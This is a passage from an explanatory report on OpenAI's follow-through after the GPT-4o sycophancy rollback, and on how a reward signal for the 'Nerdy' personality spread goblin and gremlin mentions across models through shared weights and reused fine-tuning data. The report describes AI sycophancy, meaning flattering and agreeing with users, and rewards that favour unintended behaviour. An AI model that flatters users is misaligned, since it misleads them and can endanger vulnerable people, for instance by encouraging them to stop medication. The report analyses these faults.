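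The GPT-4o these users missed was not HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier, but it still scored 0.145, nearly three times as high as its replacement. The sycophancy that OpenAI considered a fault may therefore have been part of what these users valued.

The users who protested in August may have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its readiness to agree. A model can be friendly and still tell a user that a plan is bad, and the protests don't show which quality people wanted back. They also don't show how common the feeling was, since users who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to protest. The people who complained about flattery in April and those who protested in August may have been different groups.

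OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the people who protested to keep GPT-4o would probably have rated it highly. Unless OpenAI also measured users' well-being, it could mistake emotional dependence for success in a satisfaction survey.

### OpenAI's promises since May 2025

Of its promises, OpenAI has most clearly kept the one to say more about updates. In August 2026 it published a full system card for an update to the models behind ordinary chats, which included safety scores for the May and June updates of the previous default model. It also explained that ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, would keep the July versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. This left two versions in use under each name, but readers could tell which version each product used. OpenAI is less consistent about smaller updates, as its May notice about GPT-5.5 Instant showed.

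OpenAI also kept its promise to develop sycophancy tests, publishing results for GPT-5 three months after the rollback. The later system cards report no results, so it is unknown whether every launch since then has included such a test.

It is harder to tell whether bad behavior can now block a launch. OpenAI has not publicly identified a release it stopped because of a model's personality. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it internally, but OpenAI introduced these evaluations because of the model's hacking ability and capacity to act on its own.

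In the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in simulated conversations about self-harm, significantly below the 0.967 of the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, saying that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would keep monitoring. OpenAI had also let live results outweigh a warning in April 2025, but those results reflected what users liked. In 2026, it says it looked at the quality of the responses. It also disclosed the lower score, in line with its promise to explain known limitations.

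There is little public evidence that OpenAI has run the opt-in "alpha" phase. Its figures for GPT-5 in live use came from A/B tests, in which the company assigns users to a new version instead of asking for volunteers. OpenAI had said only that it might offer some updates to volunteers first.

OpenAI also has not published a measure of long-term satisfaction or said how much weight training gives it. The user signals it described for GPT-5's router, such as preferences between responses, are mostly immediate reactions. The company may collect longer-term feedback privately, but outsiders can't check whether that feedback has changed how it trains models.

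On 29 April 2025 OpenAI also promised to offer a choice of default personalities, and it later did. A reward signal for one of those personalities caused the next well-documented training fault.

### How goblins spread from one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published exactly a year after its first post on the GPT-4o rollback, explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its verbal habits. They included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

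The numbers did not seem alarming, and staff found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. The words were especially common in responses to people who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

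The prompt could explain some of this playfulness, but staff suspected that training had amplified it. They used Codex to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally favored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

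OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words also spread to answers without it because all the personalities use the same weights. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower level without it.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers, and engineers then reuse some of those answers in supervised fine-tuning, which passes the habit on. Staff found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

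OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. But the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, outsiders discussed the instruction for days before the company explained it. OpenAI then published a command that let Codex users remove the instruction.

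| | Flattery in April 2025 | Creature words in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward involved | Users' thumbs ratings, alongside other changes | A score for a playful style |
| How it spread | A new model replaced the old one for everyone | From the Nerdy personality to other answers, and possibly through reused training data |
| Early warnings | Testers' doubts before launch, then users' complaints | Users' complaints and a researcher's request after launch |
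| Time to a remedy | Days | About four months to retire the personality; the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 |
| Main remedy | Restoring older weights | Removing the reward and filtering data |
| Published evidence | An explanation without measurements | Word counts and a comparison of reward scores |

In both cases, a reward signal favored behavior its designers had not intended, which affected users across ChatGPT. The creature words arose without a signal built from thumbs ratings, so limiting the use of those ratings would not prevent every such fault. They also caused much less harm than sycophancy, which could encourage someone to stop taking medication.

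The slower response in 2026 does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had become worse at detecting faults. The creature words were rare, spread gradually and seemed harmless, so they gave staff less reason to act than the flattery had. They were also harder to remove. In April 2025, OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, but by the time it understood the creature words, they were in several models and in the training data for the next one. Restoring older weights would not have removed them from that data. Flattering answers from GPT-4o could also have influenced later models if OpenAI reused them as training data, but it has not said whether it did.

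The creature words were easier to trace than flattery because a simple text search can find "goblin", while recognizing flattery requires a grader. OpenAI now has such a grader, since it scored answers for sycophancy when it trained GPT-5. If it still has the April training records, it could use the same method to compare how the thumbs signal and the primary reward signal scored flattering and candid answers to the same prompts. It has not published such a comparison.
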